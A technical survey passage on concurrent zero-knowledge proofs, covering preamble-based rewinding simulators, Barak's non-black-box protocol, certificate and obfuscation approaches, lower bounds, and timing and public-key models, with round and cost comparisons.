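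Some weaker guarantees are possible with fewer rounds. Three rounds are enough for witness indistinguishability under any schedule. A designer could also let the simulator take more than polynomial time. For the Richardson–Kilian protocol with a constant number of rounds, the known simulator takes m^(Θ(log m)) steps for m sessions, which the theorem permits. But this guarantees only that the verifiers learn nothing they couldn't have computed themselves in about that time, so it gives little protection to a secret they could find in that time.

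## Adding rounds: protocols that stay zero-knowledge under any schedule

Giving the simulator more places to rewind can make a protocol fully zero-knowledge under every schedule. *On the Concurrent Composition of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Richardson and Kilian, 1999) does this by putting a preamble before an ordinary zero-knowledge proof. The preamble is a series of exchanges unrelated to the statement being proved.

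### A preamble that only the simulator can use

Each exchange in the preamble is called a slot. With k slots, the protocol runs as follows:

1. The verifier picks k random strings v₁, …, vₖ of q bits each and commits to all of them.
2. In slot i, the prover commits to a string pᵢ, and then the verifier opens vᵢ.
3. After the last slot, the prover gives a zero-knowledge proof that "the statement is true, or pᵢ = vᵢ for some i".

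The honest prover commits to arbitrary strings and uses its witness for the statement. A cheating prover would have to guess some vᵢ before the verifier opens it, which succeeds with probability at most k·2^(−q). For 100 slots and 128-bit strings, this bound is about 2⁻¹²¹.

The verifier's commitments must hide its strings even from a prover with unlimited computing power, and the prover's commitments must be binding even on such a prover. Otherwise a prover might turn the verifier's commitment to vᵢ into its own commitment to the same string, without knowing the string.

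The simulator can run slot i, learn vᵢ, rewind to just before the prover's commitment, and commit to pᵢ = vᵢ. It then has a witness for the second half of the final statement, so it can finish the session without rewinding again. One successful rewind in any slot is enough, as long as the simulator doesn't rewind past the verifier's first message. If it does, the verifier picks new strings and the old ones are useless.

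Richardson and Kilian found it paradoxical that the preamble's seemingly meaningless messages could restore zero knowledge, and they doubted that these messages make the protocol safer in practice. But with the preamble, one can prove that the verifiers learn nothing.

### Why the verifier can't crowd every slot

With k slots, the verifier can no longer put all the other sessions inside a single gap the way it does in the nested schedule. Suppose there are m sessions in total, and call a slot crowded if more than 2m/k new sessions start inside it. Fewer than half of a session's slots can be crowded, because otherwise more than m sessions would have started. With 1,000 sessions and 80 slots, for example, more than 25 new sessions start in each crowded slot, so fewer than 40 slots can be crowded.

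The simulator can't predict these slots, so it makes test runs. Before committing to pᵢ, it runs the verifier ahead 100m² times. It ends a test run when the verifier opens vᵢ or when too many new sessions have started. It simulates the new sessions by the same procedure, with a new limit of 2m/k on their number. Then it returns to the starting point, commits to vᵢ if any test run revealed it, and continues. It never selects a continuation based on what the verifier sent, so the test runs don't distort the transcript.

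An uncrowded slot can still fail if every test run misses vᵢ and the verifier then opens it in the run that counts. This happens with probability at most 1/10, because a verifier that opened vᵢ more often than that would almost certainly have opened it in a test run. A session remains unsolved only if at least half of its slots fail this way, which has probability below 2^(−k/2).

The weakness of this simulator is its running time. Each level of recursion divides the number of sessions by k/2 but multiplies the work by about 100km³. If k = m^ε for a fixed ε > 0, the number of levels is constant, on the order of 1/ε, so the total work is polynomial. If k grows only like a power of log m, the number of levels grows with m and the total work exceeds every polynomial. The protocol therefore needs on the order of n^ε rounds. Any positive ε will do, but halving it roughly doubles the exponent in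 the simulator's running time.

### Rewinding by a fixed timetable

Joe Kilian and Erez Petrank removed the test runs by having the simulator rewind at times fixed in advance, whatever order the verifier chooses for its messages. This technique, called oblivious rewinding, limits the running time from the start, and a single rewind can help several sessions at once. As Kilian, Petrank and Richardson describe in *On Concurrent and Resettable Zero-Knowledge Proofs for NP*, the simulator splits the whole series of preamble messages into two halves, runs each half twice, and applies the same rule inside each half. The first run of a half only gathers information, and the second becomes part of the transcript.

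Manoj Prabhakaran, Alon Rosen and Amit Sahai kept this approach but changed the preamble and improved the analysis, as Rosen's thesis explains. Their final proof consists of n parallel copies of Blum's three-round protocol, each with a one-bit challenge. A prover that knows a challenge in advance can prepare a valid answer without a witness. The verifier therefore commits at the start to its list of challenges, σ. It also commits to k² pairs of random strings, k pairs for each slot, where the XOR of the two strings in every pair is σ.

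In each slot, the prover sends k random bits, each selecting which string of a pair the verifier must open. A real prover sees only one string from each pair, which reveals nothing about σ. But if the simulator gets answers to two different requests in the same slot, it has both strings of at least one pair and can compute σ.

Suppose there are two sessions, A and B, with three slots each. The verifier sends eight preamble messages in this order:

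| Message | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session A | commitment | | | answer 1 | | answer 2 | | answer 3 |
| Session B | | commitment | answer 1 | | answer 2 | | answer 3 | |

The prover replies to every message immediately, so each request goes out right after the session's previous message. The timetable has 64 steps, and in each step the simulator obtains one message from the verifier:

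| Steps | Messages obtained |
|---|---|
| 1–16 | 1 1 2 2 1 1 2 2 3 3 4 4 3 3 4 4 |
| 17–32 | the same again |
| 33–48 | 5 5 6 6 5 5 6 6 7 7 8 8 7 7 8 8 |
| 49–64 | the same again |

The transcript contains only the last run of each message, from steps 22, 24, 30, 32, 54, 56, 62 and 64. Doubling the number of messages quadruples the number of steps, so N messages take N² steps.

In session B, the first request follows message 2 and the answer is message 3. After the final run of message 2, the simulator obtains message 3 four times, each time with a new request and the same commitment. Two answers are enough to compute σ. In session A, the second request follows message 4 and the answer is message 6. The simulator runs the block 5–6 twice before it first reaches message 7, so it can solve session A at that point.

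Session A's third slot gives the simulator another chance, because the slot's request and answer both lie in block 7–8, which the simulator runs twice before A's final proof starts.

The other three slots don't help. Session A's first request follows message 1 and its answer is message 4, so the smallest block containing both is 1–4. That block also contains A's commitment, so a second run produces a new σ. Session B's second request follows message 3 and its answer is message 5, so the only block containing both is the full series 1–8, which the simulator runs only once. Session B's third request and answer are both in block 5–8, but so is the start of B's final proof, where the simulator already needs σ.

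For N messages, the timetable has about d = log₂ N levels of blocks. At each level, the commitment can spoil one block and the start of the final proof can spoil another, so at least k − 2d of a session's k slots remain useful. With 1,000 sessions of 56 slots each, there are 57,000 messages and 16 levels, so at least 24 slots per session are useful. If the verifier always answered, one useful slot would be enough.

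### When the verifier refuses to answer

The verifier may refuse in the first run of a block and answer in the second. The simulator then has only one answer, and the session continues. The simulator can't keep the run with the refusal instead, because the transcript would then contain more refusals than real conversations do. If the verifier answers with probability p, a refusal followed by an answer has probability p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4.

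These probabilities can be multiplied only if the blocks don't overlap, since a refusal in a large block may be the same event as a refusal in a smaller block inside it. Kilian and colleagues show that each session has at least k/(log₂(mk) + 1) − 2 useful blocks that don't overlap. For the failure probability to be negligible, this number must grow faster than log n, so k must grow faster than log² n. If the verifier chooses its schedule as it goes, their bound for each block rises from about 1/4 to 2/3, but the required growth rate of k stays the same.

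Prabhakaran, Rosen and Sahai reduced the number of rounds to slightly more than log n by also counting how often the simulator runs each block. A session may have only a few useful blocks that don't overlap, but then the simulator runs some of them many times. When it runs a block eight times, the simulation fails there only if the verifier refuses in the first seven runs and answers in the last. A single answer would be equally likely to come in any of the eight runs, so the probability of this failure is at most 1/8.

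The full proof applies this idea to the simulator's coin tosses. Suppose a string of coin tosses makes the simulation fail, and we swap the coins for the last run in one of these blocks with the coins for an earlier run. The verifier now answers in the earlier run and refuses in the last one. That refusal ends the session, as it would with a real prover, so the simulator no longer needs σ.

If the simulator runs block j a total of 2^(dⱼ) times, there are 2^(dⱼ) choices for that block, including the choice to swap nothing. Rosen shows that the exponents dⱼ add up to at least k − d, so each failing string leads to at least 2^(k−d) − 1 successful ones. The swaps can be undone, so two failing strings never lead to the same successful string. The failure probability is therefore at most 2^(d−k).

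Since d grows in proportion to log n, k only has to grow slightly faster than log n. A fixed multiple of log n isn't enough for this proof. For example, if d = 3 log₂ n and k = 10 log₂ n, the bound is n⁻⁷, which is small but not negligible. Pass, Tseng and Venkitasubramaniam (2014), in *Concurrent zero knowledge, revisited*, give a more general version of the analysis that they consider simpler.

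The lower bound for black-box simulation is on the order of log n / log log n rounds. *Concurrent Zero Knowledge Proofs with Logarithmic Round-Complexity* (Prabhakaran and Sahai, 2002) describes the remaining gap as a factor slightly larger than log log n. With base-2 logarithms, log log n is only about 4.3 for n = 1,000,000.

### What the extra rounds cost

To compare the three simulators, suppose there are 1,000 sessions, the verifier fixes its schedule in advance, and the simulation of any one session may fail with probability at most about 2⁻⁴⁰. Each message takes 100 milliseconds to arrive, and the first two protocols end with a five-round proof. The bounds above then give:

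| Simulator | Growth in rounds | Slots | Time per session | Simulator's work, in messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richardson–Kilian | n^ε | 80 | 17 seconds | more than 10²⁵ |
| Kilian–Petrank | slightly more than log² n | about 420 | 85 seconds | about 10¹¹ |
| Prabhakaran–Rosen–Sahai | slightly more than log n | 56 | 12 seconds | about 3 × 10⁹ |

These figures come from worst-case bounds, so the simulators may do better in practice. Nobody could run the simulator for Richardson and Kilian's protocol, even though the protocol itself looks fast here.

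The third protocol has 2k + 5 rounds, or 117 with k = 56 slots. Goldreich and Kahan's five-round protocol would take half a second on the same network, so concurrent security adds about 11 seconds to each login. Increasing the limit from 1,000 sessions to a million adds only ten slots, or two seconds. The verifier's first message is also large, since with 56 slots it contains commitments to 6,273 strings.

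The preamble doesn't depend on the statement, so two parties who expect to need a proof could exchange its messages in advance. Only three rounds, or 0.3 seconds, would then remain. The theorem assumes that the parties know the statement from the start, so a designer would have to check the security of this variant separately.

The simulator's running time matters to anyone who wants to deny having given a proof. In *On Constant-Round Concurrent Zero-Knowledge*, Pass and Venkitasubramaniam point out that the fixed-timetable simulators take about t² steps for a verifier that takes t steps, not counting the time to run the verifier. A verifier could feasibly take 2⁴⁰ steps, but the simulator would then need 2⁸⁰, which makes it less plausible that someone produced the transcript without a prover. In *Precise Concurrent Zero Knowledge*, Pandey, Pass and colleagues construct protocols whose simulators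 run in close to the time the verifier actually spent.

Pass and Venkitasubramaniam also reduce the number of rounds to ten, which take one second on this network. They do this by allowing both the attackers and the simulator quasi-polynomial time (n raised to a power of log n). Their simulator looks for a slot with few new sessions and rewinds it until the verifier answers again. Richardson and Kilian had claimed a similar result, but only for verifiers that never send invalid messages and fix their schedule in advance. The ten-round protocol works without these restrictions, but its cryptographic assumptions must hold against quasi-polynomial attackers.

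## Using the verifier's code: non-black-box simulation in constant rounds

The logarithmic lower bound on rounds applies only to black-box simulators. In 2001 Boaz Barak built a constant-round protocol whose simulator uses the verifier's code and never rewinds. The full version, *How to Go Beyond the Black-Box Simulation Barrier* (Barak, 2008), covers every NP statement and assumes that collision-resistant hash functions exist. Such a function compresses long strings into short ones, but no efficient algorithm can find two strings with the same hash.

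### Committing to a program

To prove a statement x, the parties proceed as follows:

1. The verifier picks a random hash function h and sends it.
2. The prover sends z, a commitment to the hash of a meaningless string of zeros.
3. The verifier sends a random string r of n bits.
4. The prover gives a witness-indistinguishable argument that "x is true, or z is a commitment to h(Π) for some program Π that outputs r on input z".

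An honest prover uses its witness for x. The simulator has no such witness, but it has the code of the cheating verifier V\*. It picks the coins of V\* itself and lets Π be the program that computes the next message of V\* with those coins built in. In step 2 it commits to h(Π). V\* replies with a string r, and Π outputs the same r on input z because it computes that reply. The simulator now has a witness for the second half of the statement, so it can carry out step 4 as an honest prover would.

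The simulator doesn't need to analyze the code. For example, V\* might compute r using a pseudorandom function with a hard-coded key. A black-box simulator could query this function any feasible number of times without finding a program for it, but here the simulator receives the program as input. The verifier can't distinguish the simulation from a real proof, because the commitment hides the program and step 4 is witness-indistinguishable.

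In a real interaction, the verifier tosses new coins after receiving z. Mallory can't predict those coins even if she has a copy of the server's software, so if she commits to one program, it outputs r with probability at most 2⁻ⁿ.

Mallory might try to choose the program after seeing r. Many programs share each hash value, so one with the right hash and the right output probably exists. The second half of the statement may therefore be true, and the protocol is safe only because she can't find such a program. So step 4 has to be an argument of knowledge, which lets us extract the program she used.

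Suppose Mallory convinces the verifier of a false statement with probability ε. We run her through step 2, send r, and extract her program. Then we rewind her to the end of step 2, send a different string r′, and extract a program again. No program can output both r and r′ on the same input, so the two programs differ but have the same hash. This succeeds with probability about ε²/4 for at least a fraction ε/2 of the hash functions. Since nobody can find such collisions efficiently, ε must be negligible. A prover with unlimited computing power could find them, so the protocol is an argument and not a proof.

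The protocol is public-coin and has negligible soundness error, a combination that no constant-round protocol with a black-box simulator can achieve for problems outside BPP. Its simulator also runs in strict polynomial time. Goldreich and Kahan did not know whether their protocol had a simulator that does this, and Barak and Yehuda Lindell later proved that no constant-round protocol for these problems has a black-box simulator that does.

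Barak's protocol also gives an example where the Fiat–Shamir heuristic fails. If the prover computes the verifier's string itself, as r = H(z) for some public function H, it can commit to a program for H and convince people of any statement, even a false one.

### Arguments about long computations

The second half of the statement in step 4 isn't an NP statement, because no fixed polynomial limits the time needed to check its witness. The designer fixes the protocol first, and V\* may then take n² or n¹⁰⁰ steps. Barak therefore allows Π slightly more than polynomial time, roughly n^(log log n) steps.

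Step 4 uses a universal argument, which goes back to work by Joe Kilian and Silvio Micali. The prover writes out a long proof about the computation, encoded so that anyone can detect an error by reading a few random places. It hashes the pieces in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one short value remains, which it sends to the verifier. The verifier names a few places in the proof, and the prover reveals them along with the hashes that link them to the short value. Further steps make the argument witness-indistinguishable.

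The verifier's work stays small however long Π runs, while the prover's work is polynomial in the actual running time of the computation it proves. An honest prover just has to prove that its witness for x is valid, so only the simulator spends time on the long computation. The best universal arguments Barak knew of needed four rounds.

### Allowing for a fixed number of sessions

When several sessions are open, V\* can receive messages from other sessions between steps 2 and 3 and use them to compute r. The program the simulator committed to then lacks part of its input. Barak solves this by changing the second half of the statement so that Π must output r when given z and an additional string y, at most half as long as r. The simulator uses the prover messages from the other sessions as y.

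Without the limit on y, Mallory could commit to a program that copies y to its output, and then choose y = r. With the limit, a fixed program can produce only about 2^(ℓ/2) different outputs, where ℓ is the number of bits in r, so a random r is among them with probability about 2^(−ℓ/2).

The string r must therefore be at least twice as long as all the prover messages in the other sessions put together. Suppose that n = 128 and that each prover sends four messages of n² bits, or about 2 kB. Each session then adds about 16 kB to r:

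| Limit on sessions | Length of r | Data for r over all sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 160 kB | 1.6 MB |
| 1,000 | 16 MB | 16 GB |
| 1,000,000 | 16 GB | 16 million GB |

For 1,000 sessions, sending r takes 1.3 seconds over a 100 Mbit/s connection, compared with 12 seconds of message delays for the best preamble protocol. For a million sessions, sending r takes 22 minutes, compared with 14 seconds for the preamble protocol. These figures exclude the time to compute the universal arguments.

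If the prover's messages grew in proportion to r, r could never be long enough. Universal arguments avoid this problem because their messages can be much shorter than the statement they prove. Barak chose r to have n⁴ bits for n sessions, or 34 MB for 128 sessions, without trying to optimise this length.

The verifier can't save bandwidth by sending a short seed that both parties expand into r, because Mallory could commit to the program that expands seeds, then supply the seed as y.

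Lindell observed that the same simulator works when other protocols of any type run alongside Barak's, as long as their total communication is limited in advance.

### Why nested sessions multiply the work

Barak notes that y can contain a short description from which Π can compute the other messages, instead of the messages themselves. The simulator generates those messages, so its code and coins describe them. It could therefore commit to a program that combines V\* with the simulator, and r would no longer have to grow with the number of sessions.

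The difficulty is the simulator's running time. Suppose that session 1 runs entirely between steps 2 and 3 of session 2, which runs entirely between steps 2 and 3 of session 3. To finish session 2, the simulator must prove a statement about a computation that includes generating the universal argument for session 1, and to finish session 3, it must prove one about a computation that includes generating the argument for session 2.

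If proving a computation takes c times as long as running it, the work for d nested sessions is at least

W(d) = c·W(d − 1), so W(d) = c^d·W(0).

With c = 100, ten nested sessions multiply the work by 10²⁰. Even with c = 2, the simulator can handle only about log n levels in polynomial time. Barak's original simulator avoids this growth because y contains the finished messages, so Π doesn't have to generate them again.

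Protocols with more rounds can avoid the problem using only collision-resistant hash functions. Vipul Goyal proved in 2013 that every NP statement has a public-coin argument that remains zero-knowledge for any polynomial number of concurrent sessions. *An Alternative Approach to Non-black-box Simulation in Fully Concurrent Setting* (Kiyoshima, 2015) gives another proof with an arguably simpler analysis. Neither simulator rewinds the main conversation, but both protocols need more rounds as n grows.

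### Assuming that the verifier knows what it committed to

The first constant-round protocol for an unlimited number of sessions relied on a knowledge assumption. Ivan Damgård proposed the original version of this assumption in 1991. It concerns someone who receives g and gᵃ, but not a, and replies with a pair C and Cᵃ. The assumption is that essentially the only way to produce such a pair is to choose an exponent c and raise both g and gᵃ to the power c. Formally, for every efficient algorithm that produces these pairs, there is an efficient extractor that also outputs c.

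If the verifier has to commit to a value in this way, the simulator can use the extractor to learn it without rewinding. However, the verifier's messages in one session may depend on values that the simulator extracted in earlier sessions. The next extractor must then work on an algorithm that contains the previous extractors. If each extractor's size is the square of the size of the algorithm it works on, an algorithm of size 1,000 leads to successive extractors of size about 10⁶, 10¹² and 10²⁴.

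In *On Constant-Round Concurrent Zero-Knowledge from a Knowledge Assumption*, Gupta and Sahai (2012) avoid this growth by strengthening the assumption. They separate the attacker's own computation from the earlier extractors and assume that the size of a new extractor depends only on the attacker's computation. Their reason is that nobody designed the earlier extractors to hide anything. The resulting protocol takes five rounds and uses groups with an additional operation called a bilinear map. It avoids the long encoded proofs that make Barak's protocol inefficient. Soundness relies on a separate assumption similar to the hardness of discrete logarithms.

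Gupta and Sahai's main evidence for the new assumption is a proof that it holds against attackers who use only the group operations, not the way a computer represents the group elements. A greater concern is that the verifier might start with outside information, such as a scrambled program that outputs valid pairs, which an extractor would have to unscramble to find the exponents. Gupta and Sahai therefore restrict what the verifier may know at the start, so anyone using the protocol inside a larger system has to check that the system respects this restriction.

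Knowledge assumptions are also hard to test, because no simple experiment can confirm a claim to produce pairs without knowing the exponents. *Constant-Round Concurrent Zero Knowledge From P-Certificates*, by Chung, Lin and Pass, also objects that assuming an extractor for every attacker is much like assuming outright that the protocol has a simulator. Such an assumption also doesn't show how to find the simulator, which matters to a user who wants to be able to deny having given a proof.

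The case for knowledge assumptions in general has since weakened. *Quantum Oblivious LWE Sampling and Insecurity of Standard Model Lattice-Based SNARKs* (2024) gives a quantum algorithm that breaks similar assumptions about learning with errors by letting an attacker create valid encodings without knowing what they contain. The attack doesn't directly affect Gupta and Sahai's assumption, which concerns discrete logarithms. But quantum computers can compute those too, and the attack makes it harder to repair the protocol by moving it to lattices.

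### Certifying each computation once

Chung and colleagues took a different approach in 2013, using what they call P-certificates. A P-certificate is a single message showing that a deterministic program produces a given output. Its length and checking time are fixed in advance, however long the program runs.

The simulator generates one certificate for each part of its computation and reuses it in all later sessions. The universal argument in a session then only has to show that the certificates are valid, which takes much less time than proving the computation, so the simulator no longer has to prove statements about how earlier universal arguments were generated.

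But the committed program now needs the certificates as input, one for each message. With a million messages and 128-bit certificates, this input is 16 MB long, so r would again have to grow with the number of sessions. If every true statement had exactly one valid certificate, the input's length wouldn't matter, because Mallory couldn't choose the input. Chung and colleagues knew of no candidate for such certificates.

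They arrange ordinary certificates in a tree instead. A second-level certificate shows that a committed program generated a group of n first-level certificates, a third-level certificate does the same for n second-level ones, and so on. With n = 128, a million first-level certificates leave 64 ungrouped at the first level, 4 at the second and 61 at the third. Only these 129 certificates, about 2 kB in total, count towards the limit on extra input. Each level multiplies the simulator's work, but a polynomial number of messages needs only a constant number of levels.

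The protocol requires collision-resistant hash functions and P-certificates that are sound against attackers with slightly more than polynomial time. The candidate for these certificates is Micali's one-message proof system, which applies the Fiat–Shamir heuristic to a protocol much like the universal argument above. Unlike a knowledge assumption, the assumption that these certificates are sound is easy to refute if it is false, because anyone can check a suspicious certificate's claim by running the program. However, without setup, the candidate protects only against attackers with no built-in advice, because the advice could include a short certificate for a false statement, if one exists.

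Chung and colleagues argued that trusting Micali's system is not very different from trusting common signature schemes, since the same kind of reasoning supports both and nobody knew of an attack. Part of that reasoning is that the system is secure when its hash function is a random oracle. This evidence now counts for less because, as Fuchsbauer and Sefranek (2026) report in *Plonk Without Random Oracles*, recent work has shown the random-oracle model to be especially problematic for proof systems. That is a reason not to treat the security of Micali's system as comparable to a standard assumption, though it isn't an attack on the system.

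The evidence is much better if all parties share a trusted random string. Choudhuri, Jain and Jin (2021), in *SNARGs for P from LWE*, construct short one-message arguments for every polynomial-time deterministic computation, assuming only that learning with errors is hard. Used as P-certificates, these arguments could provide constant-round concurrent zero knowledge with a shared string, but they would first have to be checked for soundness against slightly stronger attackers and when the attacker chooses the statement after seeing the string. The simulator here doesn't choose the string, so a user could still deny having given a proof.

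### Using program obfuscation

An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it still works but is hard to understand. Indistinguishability obfuscation guarantees that if two programs of the same size compute the same function, nobody can efficiently tell which one was obfuscated. In 2015, Chung, Lin and Pass used it to construct unique certificates in *Constant-Round Concurrent Zero-knowledge from Indistinguishability Obfuscation*. They proved that every NP statement has a constant-round concurrent zero-knowledge argument if indistinguishability obfuscation, one-way permutations and collision-resistant hash functions exist. The obfuscation and the permutations must be secure against attackers with slightly more than polynomial time. The protocol has an explicit simulator and is sound even against attackers with built-in advice.

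Each certificate in this protocol needs a reference string that depends on the statement it certifies. The verifier normally generates this string, but it can't see the statement, because the simulator must hide that it is using the second half of the argument. In an early version of the construction, the verifier sends encrypted coins, and the simulator uses them to compute an encrypted reference string without decrypting them, then commits to the result. The verifier then sends an obfuscated program that decrypts the reference string for anyone who can open the commitment. A real prover commits to zeros and never uses this program.

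Omkant Pandey, Manoj Prabhakaran and Amit Sahai had already obtained constant rounds from a stronger form of obfuscation, differing-input obfuscation, which requires that anyone who can tell two obfuscated programs apart can also find an input on which they differ. Chung and colleagues warned that this may be impossible without restricting the programs it covers.

In 2015 the known candidates for indistinguishability obfuscation relied on poorly understood algebraic tools called multilinear maps. In 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai constructed such obfuscation from four assumptions that cryptographers had studied for other purposes. This makes obfuscation the best-supported of the three routes without trusted setup, although a quantum computer would break one of the four assumptions.

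Chen, Freitag and colleagues (2025) come close to providing unique certificates without obfuscation. Their paper, *Unambiguous SNARGs for P from LWE with Applications to PPAD Hardness*, constructs one-message arguments for which it is hard to find two valid proofs of the same statement, assuming only that learning with errors is hard. They apply these arguments to PPAD, a class of problems that includes finding equilibria in games, and not to concurrent zero knowledge.

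These arguments can't simply replace the certificates in the 2015 protocol, where Mallory chooses the program that generates the reference strings. Its security proof therefore requires that no statement has two valid certificates under any reference string, even a badly formed one. The 2025 result allows second proofs to exist as long as they are hard to find. This weaker property might be enough if a trusted party chooses a single string for everyone, though that would need a full proof. In that setting, a successful cheating prover would seem to produce either a false certificate or two valid certificates for one statement.

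### Limits that apply to every simulator

Barak, Lindell and Vadhan (2005), in *Lower Bounds for Non-Black-Box Zero Knowledge*, looked for limits that hold even when the simulator can use the verifier's code. Goldreich and Oren had already ruled out two-round zero-knowledge proofs for problems outside BPP if the verifier may have auxiliary input. One result by Barak and colleagues extends this to the weaker 1985 definition, for NP-complete problems and proofs in which the honest prover always succeeds. They assume that certain problems are very hard even for circuits that can guess a witness, and that some false NP statements have no short proof that they are false.

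Another limit concerns strong proofs of knowledge, in which an extractor with a strict time limit must find the witness almost every time if a prover convinces the verifier with noticeable probability. Barak and colleagues show that constant-round zero-knowledge protocols, whether proofs or arguments, can't have this property except for problems in BPP, assuming there are pseudorandom generators that resist attackers of exponential size.

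Their remaining limit, which needs no unproven assumption, concerns resettable zero-knowledge. A protocol has this property if it stays zero-knowledge even when the verifier can restart the prover and make it reuse the same coins. Only problems in BPP have constant-round public-coin proofs with this property, even if the designer fixes the number of restarts in advance. The limit doesn't extend to arguments, since Barak and colleagues use standard assumptions to construct a constant-round public-coin argument for NP that withstands a fixed number of restarts.

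They also show that any proof of the first two limits must rely on an assumption of this type. For example, if an algorithm could find satisfying inputs for logical circuits in less than exponential time, then the parallel version of Blum's protocol would be zero-knowledge and a strong proof of knowledge. If a version of Micali's conjecture about one-message arguments is true, then two-round zero-knowledge arguments for NP exist under the 1985 definition. Nobody has shown that these arguments stay zero-knowledge even when sessions run one after another.

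None of these results rules out constant-round concurrent zero knowledge, and Barak and colleagues listed its existence as an open question. They also asked whether three rounds could be enough for zero knowledge with auxiliary input. Under newer assumptions, three rounds are enough for arguments, even with a public-coin verifier. Kiyoshima's *Public-Coin 3-Round Zero-Knowledge from Learning with Errors* assumes that learning with errors is hard even for attackers with much more than polynomial time. Its protocol also uses a single fixed hash function, so the verifier doesn't have to choose one. An attacker may have a few collisions for this function built in, but is assumed to be unable to find many different inputs with the same hash.

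## Changing the setting: timing assumptions and registered public keys

The protocols described so far have to work on a network where the adversary orders every message and the parties share nothing beforehand. Real systems usually offer more, since computers have clocks and many organisations already publish keys. A designer who can rely on either can often keep a protocol of three to five rounds, without a long preamble or a non-black-box simulator.

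### Time-outs and delays

Dwork, Naor and Sahai let each prover use its own clock to reject certain replies that take longer than a time α and to delay certain messages of its own until a time β has passed. The clocks needn't show the same time, but their speeds must be close enough that if one party measures α and another, starting no earlier, measures β, the second finishes later. If clock speeds differ by less than 10% and α is 10 seconds, β = 11 seconds is enough.

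In Goldreich and Kahan's five-round protocol, the prover can require the verifier to open its edges within 10 seconds of the colour commitments, and can wait until 11 seconds after those commitments before it opens any colours. Suppose V\* starts session B inside session A:

| Time | Session A | Session B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Prover commits to colours | |
| 1 s | | Prover commits to colours |
| 1.2 s | | Verifier opens its edges |
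| 10 s | Deadline for the verifier to open its edges | |
| 12 s | | Prover opens the colours |

The nested schedule doubles the simulator's work at every level, but it requires B to end before the verifier opens its edges in A, which the delay makes impossible. When the simulator rewinds A, it repeats at most 10 seconds of conversation. Sessions that start in that time don't reach their last message within it, so the simulator can send dummy colours in all of them. Sessions that started before A may end within those 10 seconds, but rewinding A doesn't affect their commitments, so the simulator needn't prepare them again.

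The first results in this model were four-round arguments and four-round proofs, though the proofs met only a weaker definition, which allows the simulator a small but noticeable error. Goldreich proved in *Concurrent Zero-Knowledge With Timing, Revisited* (2001) that the five-round proof is fully zero-knowledge under timing assumptions. His analysis combines two extreme schedules. In one, any number of sessions run in lockstep; in the other, sessions start and finish at different times, but only a constant number are open at once. Dwork and Naor reduced the number of rounds to three in *Zaps and Their Applications*, using functions that take a moderate, known amount of work to compute.

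If each message takes a tenth of a second to arrive, the delay lengthens a session from half a second to 11.3 seconds, only slightly less than the 12 seconds the 117-round preamble protocol takes. Setting α = 2 seconds and β = 2.2 seconds shortens it to 2.5 seconds, but verifiers on slow connections may never complete a session.

A slow network can therefore stop honest verifiers from finishing, but it doesn't endanger the prover's secret. Bad clocks are more serious: if V\* can make the clock of B's prover run ten times too fast, the 11-second delay lasts only 1.1 seconds and B can end inside A again. Even then, the sessions remain witness indistinguishable, because that guarantee holds under every schedule.

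### Shorter delays

A simulator can handle a few levels of nesting, although the exponent in its running time grows with the number of levels. Barak and Daniele Micciancio suggested using this to shorten the delay, and *Eye for an Eye* (Pass, Tseng and Venkitasubramaniam, 2009) proved that it works and improved on it. In that paper, the prover waits after the verifier's last answer. With one slot and a 10-second limit, allowing three levels of nesting reduces the wait from 10 seconds to 3.3.

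A second slot reduces the nesting depth further. A session nested inside a 10-second slot must fit both of its slots into that time, so one of them lasts at most 5 seconds. A session nested inside that one has a slot of at most 2.5 seconds, and the next has a slot of at most 1.25 seconds. A wait of 1.25 seconds therefore limits the nesting to three levels. The protocol takes ten rounds.

The prover can also adjust its wait to the verifier's speed. Suppose it measures the time t that the verifier takes, in tenths of a second, and doesn't begin the final proof until t² tenths have passed. A verifier that answers in 0.2 seconds waits until 0.4 seconds, and one that takes 2 seconds waits until 40. To fit a session inside a 10-second slot, V\* must complete the inner slot within 1 second. With one slot, a minimum wait of 0.18 seconds limits the nesting to three levels. Honest verifiers with poor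 connections also face longer delays, and Pass and colleagues leave open how severe this penalty should be on real networks.

Cohen, Kilian and Petrank's *Responsive Round Complexity and Concurrent Zero-Knowledge* (2001) avoids a fixed time limit. When a verifier is late, the prover starts again and allows twice as much time, so slow verifiers can still finish, though their sessions take longer. A session takes at most slightly more than log n times the verifier's longest delay. The later preamble protocol with slightly more than log n rounds gives the same guarantee without a clock.

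### Preparing in advance

If Alice often logs in to the same server, she needn't wait every time. Dwork and Sahai confine the delay to one preprocessing phase for each pair of prover and verifier:

1. The verifier uses a random string σ to generate a public and a private key. It sends the public key, and commits to σ and to n pairs of random strings.
2. The prover picks one string from each pair at random.
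3. Within time α of step 1, the verifier opens the chosen strings and sends the XOR of σ with each of the others.
4. The verifier proves in zero knowledge that these messages are consistent.
5. Once time β has passed since step 1, the prover reports that it is ready.

The simulator rewinds to step 2 and makes a different choice. The two sets of answers together give σ, and with it the private key. The time limits prevent any pair from both starting and completing its preprocessing within the part the simulator repeats. From then on, the verifier makes its commitments with the public key, and the simulator can read them without rewinding, as it can when a trusted centre hands out the keys.

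After the preprocessing, the prover and verifier can run any polynomial number of proofs without delays. A hundred logins would take about 19 minutes with an 11-second delay in each, but only about a minute without the delays, including the preprocessing. *Efficient Concurrent Zero-Knowledge in the Auxiliary String Model* (Damgård, 2000) shows that one-way functions are enough for this, with three rounds for each later proof.

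Di Crescenzo and Ostrovsky's *On Concurrent Zero-Knowledge with Pre-Processing* needs no clocks. The preprocessing takes three rounds, and so does each proof. But as Kilian and colleagues explain, every prover-verifier pair must finish preprocessing before any pair starts a proof. The preprocessing work also grows with the size and number of the statements to be proved later. This approach suits a fixed group of machines set up together, but not a service that new users can join at any time.

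### A public file of keys

*Resettable Zero-Knowledge* (Canetti, Goldreich and colleagues, 2000) replaces the preprocessing with a public file. Each verifier deposits a key in the file before any session starts, but provers need no keys. A prover continues a session only if the verifier names a key from the file.

The registry must guarantee that all entries are in place before the first session, that every prover can read them, and that their number stays below a fixed polynomial. It does not need to check the keys, so V\* may register many of them, including meaningless ones and ones whose secret nobody knows. A verifier may also name somebody else's key. Damgård independently proposed a similar use of registered keys, but his version requires each key to be valid and somebody to know its secret.

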